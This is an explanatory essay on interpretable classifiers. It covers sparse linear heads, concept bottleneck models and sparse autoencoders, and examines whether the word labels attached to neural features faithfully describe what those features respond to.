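# Sparse linear heads on deep features, and whether the feature labels are true

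## What a sparse head shows, and what its labels add

Deep neural networks classify images and texts accurately, but they use thousands of internal numbers that mean nothing to a person. One way to make their decisions readable is to leave nearly the whole network unchanged and replace the last layer with a sparse linear head, in which each class depends on only a few of these numbers. Researchers label each number with a word or phrase, so that a short weighted list of labels can explain a prediction, such as "yellow colour" and "citrus shape" for a photograph classified as a lemon. The labels usually come from a language model, a model that matches images with text, or a person who has looked at a few examples, and the explanation is accurate only if the labels are.

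### Backbone, features and head

Most modern classifiers have two parts, a backbone and a head. The backbone f passes an input x, such as a photograph, through many layers and produces a list of numbers z = f(x), called features. The head then computes a score for each class, the logit w·z + b. It multiplies each feature by the class's weight for that feature, adds up the products and adds a constant b, the bias. The classifier predicts the class with the highest logit.

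Wong, Santurkar and Mądry (2021), in *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks*, based a method for finding model errors on this split. Their image network, a ResNet-50, has 2,048 features. An ordinary head for ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs in 1,000 classes, gives each class a weight on every feature, for a total of about two million weights. They kept the backbone fixed and refitted the head with the elastic net, a penalty that pushes most weights to exactly zero. They found that about 20 features per class were enough for an accurate classifier.

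A feature's contribution to a logit is its weight times its value. In a hypothetical head, only three features matter for the classes "lemon" and "orange". Each feature's value is scaled so that 0 is its average over the training images and 1 is one standard deviation above that average, as in *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models* (Oikarinen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023).

| Feature | Value on this photograph | Weight for lemon | Contribution to lemon | Weight for orange | Contribution to orange |
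|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | 2.0 | 0.8 | 1.60 | −0.5 | −1.00 |
| 204 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 1331 | −1.0 | −0.6 | 0.60 | 0.9 | −0.90 |

With both biases at zero, the lemon logit is 2.95 and the orange logit is −1.15, a margin of 4.10 for lemon. Feature 17 contributes 2.60 of that margin and feature 1331 contributes 1.50. Feature 204 raises both logits equally, so it adds nothing to the margin, although it would rank second in a chart of contributions to "lemon" alone.

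If feature 17 is labelled "yellow colour", feature 204 "citrus fruit" and feature 1331 "orange colour", the table reads almost like an argument that the photograph shows a lemon because it is yellow, citrus and not orange. Real models produce lists much like this one. In the ImageNet model of Oikarinen and colleagues, the concept "citrus fruit" has strong weights for both lemon and orange, while yellow colours favour lemon. Their charts show a concept with a negative value as "NOT" that concept, which slightly overstates what the value means. A value of −1.0 puts feature 1331 below its training average, but the photograph may still contain some orange.

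### Three claims in "lemon, because yellow"

The explanation "lemon, because yellow" contains three claims, each with a different kind of support. The first is that feature 17 raised the lemon logit by 1.60. This is arithmetic, because setting the feature to zero and leaving the others alone lowers the logit by exactly that amount. The second is that feature 17 was active on this photograph, an observation anyone can repeat by running the network. The third is that feature 17 means "yellow". This is a hypothesis about how the backbone behaves across many images, most of which nobody has looked at, and the head provides no evidence for or against it. Renaming the feature "waxy peel" or "white background" would leave every weight, contribution and prediction unchanged.

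Sparsity only makes the arithmetic easier to follow. A person can take in 20 products but not 2,048, yet shortening the list does not make the feature labels any more accurate. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016), which predates most of the designs discussed here, argued that every part of a model can have an intuitive explanation only if the inputs are themselves interpretable. Linear models on anonymous features do not meet that condition. The essay also warns against reading too much into the weights even when the inputs are well named. For example, the weight linking vaccination to flu risk can be positive or negative, depending on whether the model also includes indicators of old age, infancy or weak immunity.

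In one of Oikarinen and colleagues' own cases, two of the three claims were true and the third was false. Their model classified an ImageNet picture of a strainer as a "poke bonnet", a kind of hat. When they changed the value of the feature labeled "a hat" from 2.70 to zero, the prediction changed to "strainer", which was correct. The feature was active and its contribution decided the outcome, but its label was wrong for this image, as the researchers could tell by looking at the picture.

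### Where the words come from

A designer can choose a label and train a feature to match it, or find a feature and then look for a label that fits.

In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) named the concepts before training. One part of their model computes a score for each concept, and another part predicts the class from those scores alone. The model was trained on concept annotations supplied by people. For knee x-rays, radiologists had graded 10 clinical concepts, such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint space. For 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, the annotations covered 112 attributes, such as wing colour and beak shape. Koh and colleagues trained the two parts independently, one after the other, or jointly, and each time measured task accuracy, such as whether the species was right, separately from concept accuracy, such as whether the wing colour was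 right. The jointly trained bird model got 19.9% of species and 3.1% of concepts wrong.

The separate concept figure matters because the model's main selling point is that people can correct its concept scores. A radiologist who sees that the "bone spur" was an artefact can overwrite that score, and the model will recompute the diagnosis. As Koh and colleagues point out, this is valid only to the extent that the predicted concepts match the true ones, and a skewed validation set can make a score that tracks something else look accurate. Their bird annotations also may not fit the individual bird in a photograph. To remove noise, they took a majority vote within each species, so if most crows in the data have black wings, every crow is labelled as having them.

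Few datasets come with annotations of this kind, and many later designs take them from CLIP instead. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained CLIP on 400 million images paired with text from the internet. An image encoder and a text encoder map their inputs to vectors in a shared space. In every batch of N pairs, training raises the cosine similarity (the cosine of the angle between two vectors) of the N true pairs and lowers it for the N² − N wrong pairings. The trained model can then score any image against any phrase. Radford and colleagues used the vectors of class names as the weights of a ready-made linear classifier. An image's score against a phrase like "yellow colour" can similarly serve as a surrogate label, a concept annotation that a model has produced in place of a person. But because CLIP learned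 which text goes with which picture, a high score for "yellow" could reflect yellow itself or something that tends to appear in the same captions.

Sparse autoencoders start from the features. They answer a problem with single neurons, which often respond to several unrelated things: Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, describe one in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. A sparse autoencoder rewrites the network's activation vector z as a sum of learned directions,

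z ≈ b + a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + a₃d₃ + …,

where each d is a fixed direction, each a is its activation on the current input (never negative), and b is a constant vector. Training penalises two things, the squared error of the reconstruction and the total of the activations, so only a few directions are active on any one input. From a layer of 512 neurons Bricken and colleagues obtained, in the run they studied most closely, a dictionary of 4,096 entries, or latents. The latents tend to be tidier than neurons. They also come out of training with numbers and no names.

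Researchers usually name such a feature by sorting text or images by how strongly the feature responds, then describing what the top items share. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, tried this on the language model BERT. For neuron 221, each of three datasets produced a list that would have supported a confident label on its own, but the lists differed. The top Quora questions were about the meaning of songs, the top Wikipedia sentences described events and began with a date, and the top sentences from novels described people taking a document, a business card or a walkie-talkie out of somewhere.

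Bolukbasi and colleagues found patterns in the top examples about as often for random directions in the activation space as for neurons. Two annotators agreed on a pattern in 27 of 33 lists for random directions and 20 of 25 for neurons, compared with 4 of 29 lists of sentences picked at random. So a coherent set of top examples is weak evidence that a feature has a single meaning, or even that it is a natural unit of the network.

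Language models have since taken over the job of inspecting examples. In 2023 OpenAI had GPT-4 write labels for neurons of the older model GPT-2. According to *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024), GPT-4 received passages on which a neuron was active and wrote a short explanation of the pattern. OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* covers all 307,200 neurons and reports that the vast majority of the explanations score poorly. Practice has become more careful. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives the labelling model up to ten top examples plus five from each quarter of the feature's activation range, then tests the label on separate articles that include passages where the feature is inactive.

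### When a label is faithful

A label is faithful to the degree that the feature is active when, and only when, what the label names is present. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) uses nearly the same standard, interpreting a label as the claim that the neuron activates on "all and only" the inputs the label picks out. In a false positive, the feature is active but the named thing is absent, and in a false negative, the named thing is present but the feature is inactive. The paper gives examples of both for a GPT-2 neuron labeled "days of the week". The neuron was active on "Wednesday" but inactive on a "Thursday" reserved for grocery shopping, which is a false negative. It was also active in a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence that mentions no day, which is a false positive.

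Huang and colleagues drew 300 neurons from those with the highest-scoring automatic labels. On average, a neuron was active on 64% of the test inputs that matched its label, and 50% of the inputs that activated the neuron matched the label. They call the 64% precision and the 50% recall because they treat the label as a prediction of when the neuron is active. The two terms would be swapped if the neuron were treated as a detector of the concept.

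Which error occurs depends on whether the label is too narrow or too broad. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, imagine a neuron for pets and six pictures: a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The neuron is active on the first three. The label "dog" is too narrow and makes the cat a false positive, while "animal" is too broad and makes the bear, the monkey and the flamingo false negatives. Someone who checks only the pictures that activate the neuron will notice that "dog" is wrong, but however many they inspect, they cannot discover that "animal" is too broad, because all of those pictures show animals.

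Real features are also graded, so the answer depends on the activation level at which one counts a feature as active. Bricken and colleagues studied a latent for Arabic script, which makes up 0.13% of the training tokens (the word fragments a language model works on) but 81% of the tokens on which this latent is active. That share is 25% where the latent is barely active and 98% at its highest activations. Low activations count for less in a linear head, which reduces the problem. "Arabic script" is a good but inexact label for this latent, which also misses some Arabic text. In a random sample, it was inactive on all five occurrences of the prefix "al-", the Arabic definite article, and a different latent was active in exactly those places.

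For concept bottlenecks there is a formal version. Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026), in *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, consider the concept projection π, the map from backbone activations to concept scores, and call it faithful if it minimises the expected error

E[ L(π(f(x)), c) ],

where c stands for the true concepts of input x, L is a measure of error, and the average runs over the inputs of the actual task. The last condition is a useful one. A "yellow" score that works on paint samples and fails on fruit is unfaithful for a fruit classifier. But "minimises" is a relative standard, and the best projection of a simple kind, say a linear one, may still make many mistakes. A person reading an explanation needs to know how many, which is why a matter of degree serves better here than a yes or no.

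### Leakage and accuracy

Accuracy and leakage are both easy to confuse with faithful labels. The head's accuracy is the share of inputs it classifies correctly. Leakage is class information that the concept scores carry beyond what the named concepts contain. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) expresses this in terms of mutual information, so that a score leaks when it shares more information with the class than the concept's true value does. Scores can also leak information about each other, which *Measuring What Matters* (2026) measures as the information that two predicted concepts share beyond what their true values share.

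Feature labels can be wrong even when the head classifies every image correctly and there is no leakage. Suppose half the images show yellow lemons and half show orange-coloured oranges, and someone has swapped the two colour labels, so that the feature called "yellow colour" tracks orange and the one called "orange colour" tracks yellow. The head still sorts every image correctly, although both labels are false on every image. Each score carries exactly as much information about the class as the true concept would, so there is no leakage by the definition above. Here a reader could spot the swap from the weights, because "lemon" would have a negative weight on "yellow", but few readers could spot one among the finer markings of 200 bird species. Accuracy doesn't reveal false labels either; Schmalwasser and colleagues found that even random projections, which have no meaning, can support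 a competitive classifier.

Leakage can occur even when labels pass an accuracy check. In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) trained a network to score handwritten digits for "is a 4" and "is a 5", using data that contained no 4s or 5s. The right answer to both questions is always no, so the true concepts don't help to tell odd digits from even ones, and a guess is right half the time. A second network, given only the two scores, was 69% accurate. The scores are probabilities, and the difference between 0.02 and 0.04 still reflects where the image lies relative to the others, even though both round to "no". *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) gives a more concrete example, in which a score for "young" encodes the name of a basketball team and so helps the model to predict "male".

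A head can also be weak because its features match their labels. In *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, Saralajew and Pastor (2026) tested how well concept scores alone can identify the species in the bird photographs that Koh and colleagues had used. Accuracy was 72% with an ordinary backbone. It fell to 43%, close to what the human concept annotations support, when they restricted the backbone to small patches of the image, which keeps much of the surrounding class information out of the scores. Joint training on the species task raised species accuracy again but lowered concept accuracy.

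## Sparse decision layers on image and text classifiers

A sparse head can also use features that nobody has named. Wong and colleagues fitted sparse heads to existing image and text classifiers, then tried to find out what the features the heads kept respond to. They hoped to catch accidental patterns that a network relies on, such as a fence behind a baseball player, without having to annotate a dataset first. The image classifiers were ResNet-50s for ImageNet and for Places-10, a dataset of ten scene types. The text classifiers were versions of BERT that classify film reviews as positive or negative, or Wikipedia comments as toxic or non-toxic.

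### Fitting the head

The elastic net is an old method from statistics. Let x be the features of one training example, each rescaled to mean 0 and variance 1, let y be the target, and let N be the number of examples. The method chooses weights β and a bias β₀ that minimise

(1/2N) Σᵢ (xᵢ·β + β₀ − yᵢ)² + λ [ ½(1 − α) Σⱼ βⱼ² + α Σⱼ |βⱼ| ].

The first term is the prediction error, and the bracketed term is a penalty on the weights. λ sets the size of the penalty, and α divides it between the squares of the weights and their absolute values. This version is for predicting a number. For predicting classes, a logistic loss replaces the squared error.

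The absolute-value penalty makes some weights exactly zero. At each step the solver changes the weights a little to lower the prediction error, then moves every weight towards zero by a fixed amount. If that amount is 0.02, a weight of 0.30 shrinks to 0.28, while a weight of 0.015 becomes zero. The squared penalty shrinks the remaining weights slightly further and makes highly correlated features enter the head together, where the absolute-value penalty alone might keep one and drop the others. A zero weight is therefore poor evidence that the network doesn't use what the feature detects, since another feature with a nonzero weight may carry the same information.

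The right λ isn't known in advance, so Wong and colleagues fitted a series of heads with different values. They started with the smallest λ that made every weight zero and lowered it through 100 values to a thousandth of its starting value, beginning each fit from the previous solution. This series, called the regularization path, runs from a head that uses no features towards a dense one. The order in which features enter along the path also roughly ranks their usefulness.

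Existing solvers could not handle such a path for ImageNet, which has over a million training images, so the team built their own, GLM-SAGA. It processes small batches of examples on a graphics processor. For each batch, it computes the gradient (the direction of change that affects the error most), subtracts the gradient it stored when it last processed those examples, and adds the average of all the stored gradients. This correction removes much of the noise from small batches. Full gradients for every example would take too much memory, so the solver stores only each example's prediction errors, one per class. In a linear model, multiplying these errors by the features gives the gradient. On 50,000 small photographs from the CIFAR-10 dataset, GLM-SAGA took 33 minutes, compared with 776 minutes for the standard package glmnet on an ordinary processor. The full ImageNet path took about six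 hours. Several later concept bottlenecks reuse the solver.

To choose one head from the path, they held out 10% of the training data and took the sparsest head whose accuracy on that data was within 5% of the best. They call this threshold illustrative, and a user who cares more about accuracy could pick a denser head. On ImageNet, the chosen head scored 72.24% on test images, compared with 74.03% for the dense head. The drop was larger on Places-10, from 83.30% to 77.40%.

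### How much of a decision the top features cover

Another option is to keep the dense head and list only its largest weights. To test how far such a list can be trusted, Wong and colleagues measured accuracy using only the k features with the largest weights, and again using only the remaining features.

| Task | k | All features: dense | All features: sparse | Top k only: dense | Top k only: sparse | Without top k: dense | Without top k: sparse |
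|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 10 | 74.03 | 72.24 | 58.46 | 69.78 | 55.22 | 10.84 |
| ImageNet, robust network | 10 | 61.23 | 59.99 | 28.99 | 45.82 | 34.65 | 19.83 |
| Film reviews | 5 | 91.51 | 90.37 | 53.10 | 90.37 | 91.28 | 50.92 |
| Toxic comments | 5 | 83.33 | 82.47 | 55.35 | 82.33 | 57.87 | 50.00 |
| Severely toxic comments | 5 | 71.53 | 67.57 | 50.00 | 50.00 | 50.14 | 50.00 |

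For the ordinary ImageNet network, the sparse head keeps nearly all its accuracy with only ten features per class and loses most of it when those features are removed. The dense head classifies more than half the images correctly with only its ten largest weights per class or without them, so a list of those weights leaves out many features that would work almost as well. The problem is more pronounced for film reviews, where the dense head's five largest weights are nearly useless on their own and removing them barely lowers its accuracy.

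The pattern does not hold for severely toxic comments, where even the sparse head's accuracy falls to 50.00%, which is chance on this balanced test set, when it keeps only its top five features. A classifier that puts every comment in the same class would also score exactly 50%, so some of these drops to 50%, for both dense and sparse heads, may come from a shifted threshold rather than lost information.

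The team also tested whether people can use the shorter list, recruiting annotators on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. They picked 100 ImageNet classes at random and built ten tasks per class for each head. Each task showed five features, drawn at random from those with a substantial weight for the class in that head, along with their weights. Each feature appeared as a feature visualization, a synthetic picture that an optimiser has adjusted until the feature responds strongly. Annotators, who never learned the name of the class, chose which of three photographs best matched the features. One photograph came from the top 0.01% of test images by the model's probability for the class, one from between the 98th and 99th percentiles, and one from between the 90th and 95th. The right answer was the photograph with the highest probability, regardless of what it showed.

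The annotators chose correctly in 63.0% of tasks for the sparse head and 35.6% for the dense head, where guessing would give 33.3%. The sparse head kept its advantage when the correct photograph belonged to a different class from the target (57.3% against 30.6%), so the annotators had learned something about the model's mistakes as well as its correct predictions.

This is good evidence that five features explain more of a sparse head than of a dense one. It is weaker evidence that the features are meaningful, because both heads use the same features, and five are a larger share of a short list. The choice of network also made the task easier. Wong and colleagues used one trained to resist adversarial changes to its input, because visualizations of ordinary networks are often hard to make out. The sparse head in this study had about 39 features per class and was 57.65% accurate. No labels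 appeared in the task, so an annotator could match a feathery picture to a feathery photograph without deciding whether the feature means "feather", "quill" or "fine parallel lines".

### Where the words enter

For text, the words come from LIME, a method that estimates how much each part of an input affects a model's output. LIME usually explains a class score, but here the researchers applied it to individual features. They averaged each word's estimated effect over every validation sentence that contained it and drew the 30 strongest words as a word cloud, with one cloud for words that raise the feature and another for words that lower it. Averaging over the whole validation set makes the clouds less sensitive to a few odd sentences than a list of top examples would be. A person still has to decide what the words in a cloud have in common.

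The researchers described some image features themselves after looking at the visualizations. For the class "quill", for example, they described a feather-like texture and a glass bottle in the background. They also showed crowdworkers images that strongly activated a feature, three from each of two classes that share it, such as xylophones and ice lollies. The workers said whether the six images had a pattern in common, briefly described it in their own words, and marked it as part of the object or of its surroundings. Using two classes was sensible because three pictures of xylophones have many things in common that may not affect the feature. Workers found a shared pattern in 20% more cases for the sparse head than for the dense one.

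All six pictures activated the feature, though, so workers could not tell when a description was too broad. They might write "bright colours" for a feature that activates only on stripes of several colours side by side.

### Readings tested by changing the input

The most convincing test concerned toxic comments. In Toxic-BERT, words for nationalities, religions and sexual identities made up 27% of the word clouds for features that count towards toxicity. In Debiased-BERT, a model trained to remove that bias, these words no longer appeared in those clouds, but they made up 43% of the clouds for features that count towards *non*-toxicity. If the clouds describe the features correctly, mentioning a religion should push Debiased-BERT towards classifying an abusive comment as non-toxic. Wong and colleagues tested this by adding the word "christianity" to the end of toxic sentences that the sparse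 version had classified correctly. The prediction flipped to non-toxic 74.4% of the time. With the original dense head, the same altered sentences were classified as non-toxic 62.2% of the time, so the sparse head had revealed a weakness that the original model also had but that was hard to see in its dense weights.

The researchers did not report how often a neutral word in the same place flips the prediction, and the three examples they print all start at a score of 0.51 or 0.52, barely above the threshold of 0.5. The experiment tests the model from input to output, so it supports the claim that identity words count against toxicity in Debiased-BERT but does not show whether any single feature deserves the label "religion".

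A second experiment tested individual features more directly. Given a film review, the procedure finds the features for which some word in the sentence is evidence for the predicted sentiment, picks one of these features at random, and replaces the word with one from that feature's opposite cloud. Changing "something likable about the marquis" to "something irritating about the marquis" lowered the score from 0.73 to 0.34. Such swaps flipped the prediction 73.1% of the time for the sparse head and 52.2% for the dense head. The comparison favours the sparse head's clouds, but "irritating" would lower the score of almost any competent sentiment classifier. A stricter test would use words from the feature's cloud that have no obvious sentiment of their own.

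The evidence for images is thinner. The team pasted a chain-link fence or water into photographs from other classes, and the sparse model then predicted "ballplayer" or "snorkel". They describe the effect as consistent but show only selected examples and give no success rate. Most of the crowdworkers' free-text descriptions were not tested this way, and neither were the feather texture and the glass bottle.

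Errors received a different kind of test. For a misclassified image, the researchers computed how much each feature favoured the predicted class over the correct one,

γᵢ = (W[p, i] − W[l, i]) · fᵢ,

where p is the predicted class, l the correct class, W the weights and fᵢ the feature's value. This is the margin contribution from the lemon table. In the robust network, setting the top feature to zero corrected 26% of all errors, 5,673 images in total. Annotators, shown only the picture and the visualizations, judged that this feature matched the image in about 71% of cases, against 17% for a randomly chosen feature. The zeroing proves that the feature caused the error. The annotators' judgement makes it plausible that something visible in the image triggered it. Nobody removed that visible thing from the photograph to see whether the feature went quiet, so a suggestion such as collecting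 more pictures of maracas without red tips remains a guess about the cause.

### Five features per class

Twenty features are still a lot to take in. *Take 5* (Norrenbrock, Rudolph and Rosenhahn, 2023) aimed for an average of five per class, citing the psychologist George Miller's estimate that people can consider about seven things at once. It also cut the total from 2,048 features to 50, so that a person could examine every one. The resulting model is called the SLDD-Model, for sparse low-dimensional decision.

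Their procedure first trains the network with an extra loss that encourages features to respond to different places in the image. It then selects 50 features one at a time with an adapted GLM-SAGA and fits a regularization path on them to obtain a head with about five weights per class. Finally, it freezes the head and trains the rest of the network further so that the features adapt to their assigned classes.

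The final training improves accuracy substantially. On ImageNet, a head with 50 features and at most five per class on average was 44.8% accurate before this training and 72.8% after it, compared with 76.1% for the dense network. With all 2,048 features available and the same limit per class, accuracy rose from 62.2% to 76.7%, slightly better than the dense head. On the bird photographs, the 50-feature model reached 84.0%, compared with 86.6% for the dense one.

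Fine-tuning therefore changes the features, so a label attached earlier would be out of date. Each feature must also serve many classes. With 1,000 classes, five features per class and 50 features in total, the average feature is used for 100 classes. Training pushes it to be active on whatever those 100 classes share, or on any collection of cues that distinguishes them from the rest, and a short phrase may not describe such a collection. The diversity loss does not prevent this, because two features can respond to different parts of a bird and each still respond to several things.

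Norrenbrock and colleagues named the features after fine-tuning. For birds they used the human attribute annotations and computed, for each attribute and feature,

C = (mean activation with the attribute − mean activation without it) / (highest activation − lowest activation).

Suppose a feature ranges from −1 to 4 and averages 1.5 on birds with a needle-shaped bill and 0.3 on the others. Then C = (1.5 − 0.3) / (4 − (−1)) = 0.24, which is above the 20% threshold for displaying matches. Some features matched colours and others matched shapes. One matched needle-shaped bills and had a nonzero weight for all four species in which that attribute is common. Some features matched no attribute.

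A feature can score 0.24 and still produce many false positives and false negatives, because the score compares two averages and doesn't measure how much the groups overlap. The score also can't distinguish the bill from anything else those four species have in common, so a feature that responded to their size or posture would score well on "needle-shaped bill" too. For aircraft, no attributes were available, so the researchers looked at example images and named one feature "four engines". They acknowledge that a single feature can refer to several aspects and recommend examining each one thoroughly, which is possible with only 50 features.

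Later work in this line changed the head more than the way features are named. *Q-SENN* (2023) quantizes the weights, restricting them to a few values, and alternates between fitting the head and training the features. *QPM* (2025) drops the regularization path and instead solves one optimization problem with yes-or-no variables to select the features and decide which classes use them. Every class gets the same number of features, which, according to *QPM*, makes features detect general concepts shared by several classes when they might otherwise detect a whole class. Any fine-tuned head runs this risk, and a feature that recognizes one species outright would make the list of features very short but explain nothing. Giving every class the same number of features makes this shortcut less useful in training, but it doesn't name the shared concepts or check whether a name is correct.

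### Whether single neurons have one meaning

All these heads depend on single features having meanings simple enough to name. Sparse autoencoders became popular largely because researchers doubted that single features had such meanings, and in late 2026 several groups argued that this doubt was excessive.

In October, Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* treated a neuron's positive and negative activations as separate "poles". In preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, roughly 90% of poles had one main job, often with small related offshoots. Another 7% or so had two related jobs, and 2–4% were not yet understood. OpenAI's 2023 project on GPT-2, which Cammarata started, had found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

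The image results bear more directly on sparse heads, which take a network's last layer as input. Almost no last-layer neurons were easy to interpret in InceptionV1, an image classifier used in much early interpretability work. Cammarata retrained it with later architectural improvements, keeping its size and training data the same, and judged 99–100% of the last-layer neurons easy to interpret. If that result holds for other image networks, part of the difficulty of naming features came from old architectures and weak tools.

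However, having "one main job" is a looser standard than having a faithful label. Cammarata notes that the percentages depend on the threshold for weak activations and on what counts as one thing. A neuron for the Titanic also responds weakly to stories of other voyages and to steam engines. Another neuron first detected the letters "iy" during training, then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which contains neither string. Both neurons' behavior makes sense once explained, but the obvious short label for each would be wrong on some inputs.

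Cammarata's colleagues Tigges, Kowal and others (2026) tested written descriptions more directly in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. AI agents described neurons of the model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, and a judge model used the descriptions to predict whether a neuron would be active on a given passage. The judge was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text. Random text is an easy comparison. Describing the pet neuron too broadly, as "animals", would still do well, since few random passages mention a monkey or a flamingo. Their simulation test is harder because it requires predicting the activation on each token. When a neuron was disabled, substituting the predicted values undid 73% of the recoverable damage in the range where the neuron is strongly active.

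That range matters because they also found that most of a neuron's influence comes from activations above the 97th percentile and below the 3rd. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of activations on each pass raised the model's prediction loss by only 2.9%. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, had already reported that neurons give descriptions as sparse as those from sparse autoencoders. Across 23 open models, inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, found that larger models need a smaller share of their neurons per token but more neurons in total, about twenty times as many in the largest Gemma 3 model as in the smallest. These descriptions therefore contain far more items than the five or twenty in a sparse head.

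In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026), two researchers at Anthropic, looked at what neurons do to the output. Each neuron in the models they studied adds one fixed vector, multiplied by the neuron's activation, to the network's running state. They found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds the name "John" both when the prompt is about who wrote one of the Gospels and when it is about John the Ripper, a program that cracks passwords. Someone who looked only at the texts that activate this neuron would think it mixes software with scripture, but it adds the same name in both cases.

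This result is less useful for a sparse head than it first appears, because the head's weights already show which classes each feature raises and lowers. Describing feature 17 as "the feature that adds lemon" would be accurate but wouldn't explain why a particular photograph was classified as a lemon. An explanation needs to identify what in the input made the feature active, and the John neuron is still hard to describe in those terms. In the companion piece, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) used neurons to detect harmful text. The neurons generally beat keyword search but usually did less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. So a neuron whose description fits the harmful category tends to track it only roughly.

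The evidence from language models also concerns hidden units deep inside the network, whereas the BERT heads of Wong and colleagues take the network's final output vector as input. On balance, the 2026 findings make it more likely that a given feature has a core meaning that can be named, but they do not make it likely that a phrase taken from a few top examples describes the feature across the full range of values that a head multiplies by its weight.

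### One weight for two ends of a feature

The automatic description of the John neuron does not mention John, and the neuron has its effect through *negative* activations. This points to a difficulty for any linear head, because the head applies the same weight to a feature's positive and negative activations.

The difficulty is mild in a ResNet-50, because one label is enough for a feature's whole scale. The last layer sets negative values to zero before averaging over the image, so a feature's lowest possible value means that the network detected nothing. Negative numbers appear only when the solver rescales each feature to mean 0, as Norrenbrock and colleagues point out for the values in their figures.

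BERT's features can take negative values, and both the high and low ends may respond to something. For the film-review feature behind the word swaps, the ends are opposites, with "marvel" on one side and "failure" on the other, so a single label such as "praise" covers both well enough. But training doesn't guarantee opposites. Suppose a feature's high end responds to praise and its low end responds to mentions of horror films. With a weight of 0.5 for "positive review", a value of +2 adds 1.0 to the score and a value of −2 subtracts 1.0. In the second case, the model lowers the score because the review mentions horror films, and the review may still be full of praise. A reader who knows the feature as "praise" will conclude that the review contains none.

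The arithmetic shows what the single weight assumes. Write a for the raw activation, a⁺ for its positive part and a⁻ for the size of its negative part, so that a = a⁺ − a⁻ and only one of the two is ever above zero. Then

w·a = w·a⁺ + (−w)·a⁻.

A signed feature therefore behaves like two features whose weights must be equal and opposite. If praise is good evidence for a positive review and horror is no evidence either way, the head cannot represent that with this feature alone, so it has to compromise on w or cancel the unwanted half with other features. Splitting the feature in two before fitting would let the elastic net fit each weight separately and drop either half, and each half would have its own label. It would also double the number of candidate features and leave up to twice as many labels to check.

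## Label-free concept bottlenecks

With a sparse head on existing features, someone still has to work out what each feature responds to. Oikarinen and colleagues instead started with a list of concept phrases, generated with GPT-3, and trained one feature to match each phrase. They called the result a label-free concept bottleneck model because it uses CLIP's image-text scores in place of human concept annotations. The method works with any image backbone, and they used it to build the first concept bottleneck model at the scale of ImageNet.

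### Choosing the phrases

For every class, the team asked GPT-3 for the most important features for recognizing it, the things most often seen around it, and the broader categories it belongs to. They ran each prompt twice and pooled the answers. For the bird photographs, they asked only for the recognizing features. When the team instead took concepts from ConceptNet, an existing database of everyday facts, accuracy on birds fell from 74.31% to 2.19%, because ConceptNet could not generate concepts for names such as "Groove billed Ani". On ImageNet, the same change lowered accuracy by less than half a percentage point.

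The pooled answers include class names, duplicates and things the photographs don't show, so the method applies five filters. The table shows how these filters changed the list of 177 phrases for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of ten kinds of animals and vehicles.

| Filter | What it removes | Examples removed | Phrases left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Phrases over 30 characters | "white spots on the fur (in some cases)" | 174 |
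| Class names | Phrases with a text similarity above 0.85 to a class name | "a car", "vehicle", "truck driver" | 164 |
| Duplicates | Phrases with a text similarity above 0.9 to one already on the list | "4 wheels", "the ocean" | 154 |
| Presence | Phrases whose five highest CLIP scores average below 0.25 | "legs", "passengers" | 147 |
| Projection | Phrases whose trained feature agrees too little with CLIP | "a wheel", "a bed" | 142 |

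The presence filter removes concepts with low CLIP scores, with the aim of excluding those missing from the training images. But CLIP can score a phrase low even when the thing is in the picture. "Legs", for example, can hardly be missing from CIFAR-10, which contains thousands of horses and deer. The team had to set the cut-off separately for each dataset, from 0.25 for CIFAR to 0.28 for ImageNet, partly because CLIP gives lower scores to low-resolution images.

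The phrase "four wheels" survived the filters because it is short, its wording is not too close to "automobile" or "truck", and its five highest CLIP scores were high enough. The duplicates filter kept it and dropped "4 wheels". The next step gives it a feature.

### Training a feature for each phrase

Write E_I(xᵢ) for CLIP's vector for image i and E_T(tⱼ) for its vector for phrase j. The method stores their dot products in a table with one row per training image and one column per phrase:

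Pᵢⱼ = E_I(xᵢ) · E_T(tⱼ).

The column for "four wheels" holds the surrogate labels for that concept. The concept projection is a matrix W_c, random at first, that multiplies the backbone's features. Each of its rows produces one concept score as a weighted sum of all the features. Let q be the list of "four wheels" scores across the training images and p the matching column of P. Training adjusts W_c to raise the similarity

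sim(q, p) = (q̄³ · p̄³) / (‖q̄³‖ ‖p̄³‖).

A bar over a list means that the list has been rescaled to mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the cube applies to each entry separately, and ‖·‖ is the length of a vector. Oikarinen and colleagues call this similarity cos-cubed. The loss is minus the sum of the similarities over all phrases.

Cubing the values gives the most extreme images the most weight. An image three standard deviations above average on both lists adds 27 × 27 = 729 to the dot product, while an image one standard deviation above average on both adds 1. This is a sensible way to find out what a feature responds to most strongly, but the head also uses the values closer to average, which training hardly constrained.

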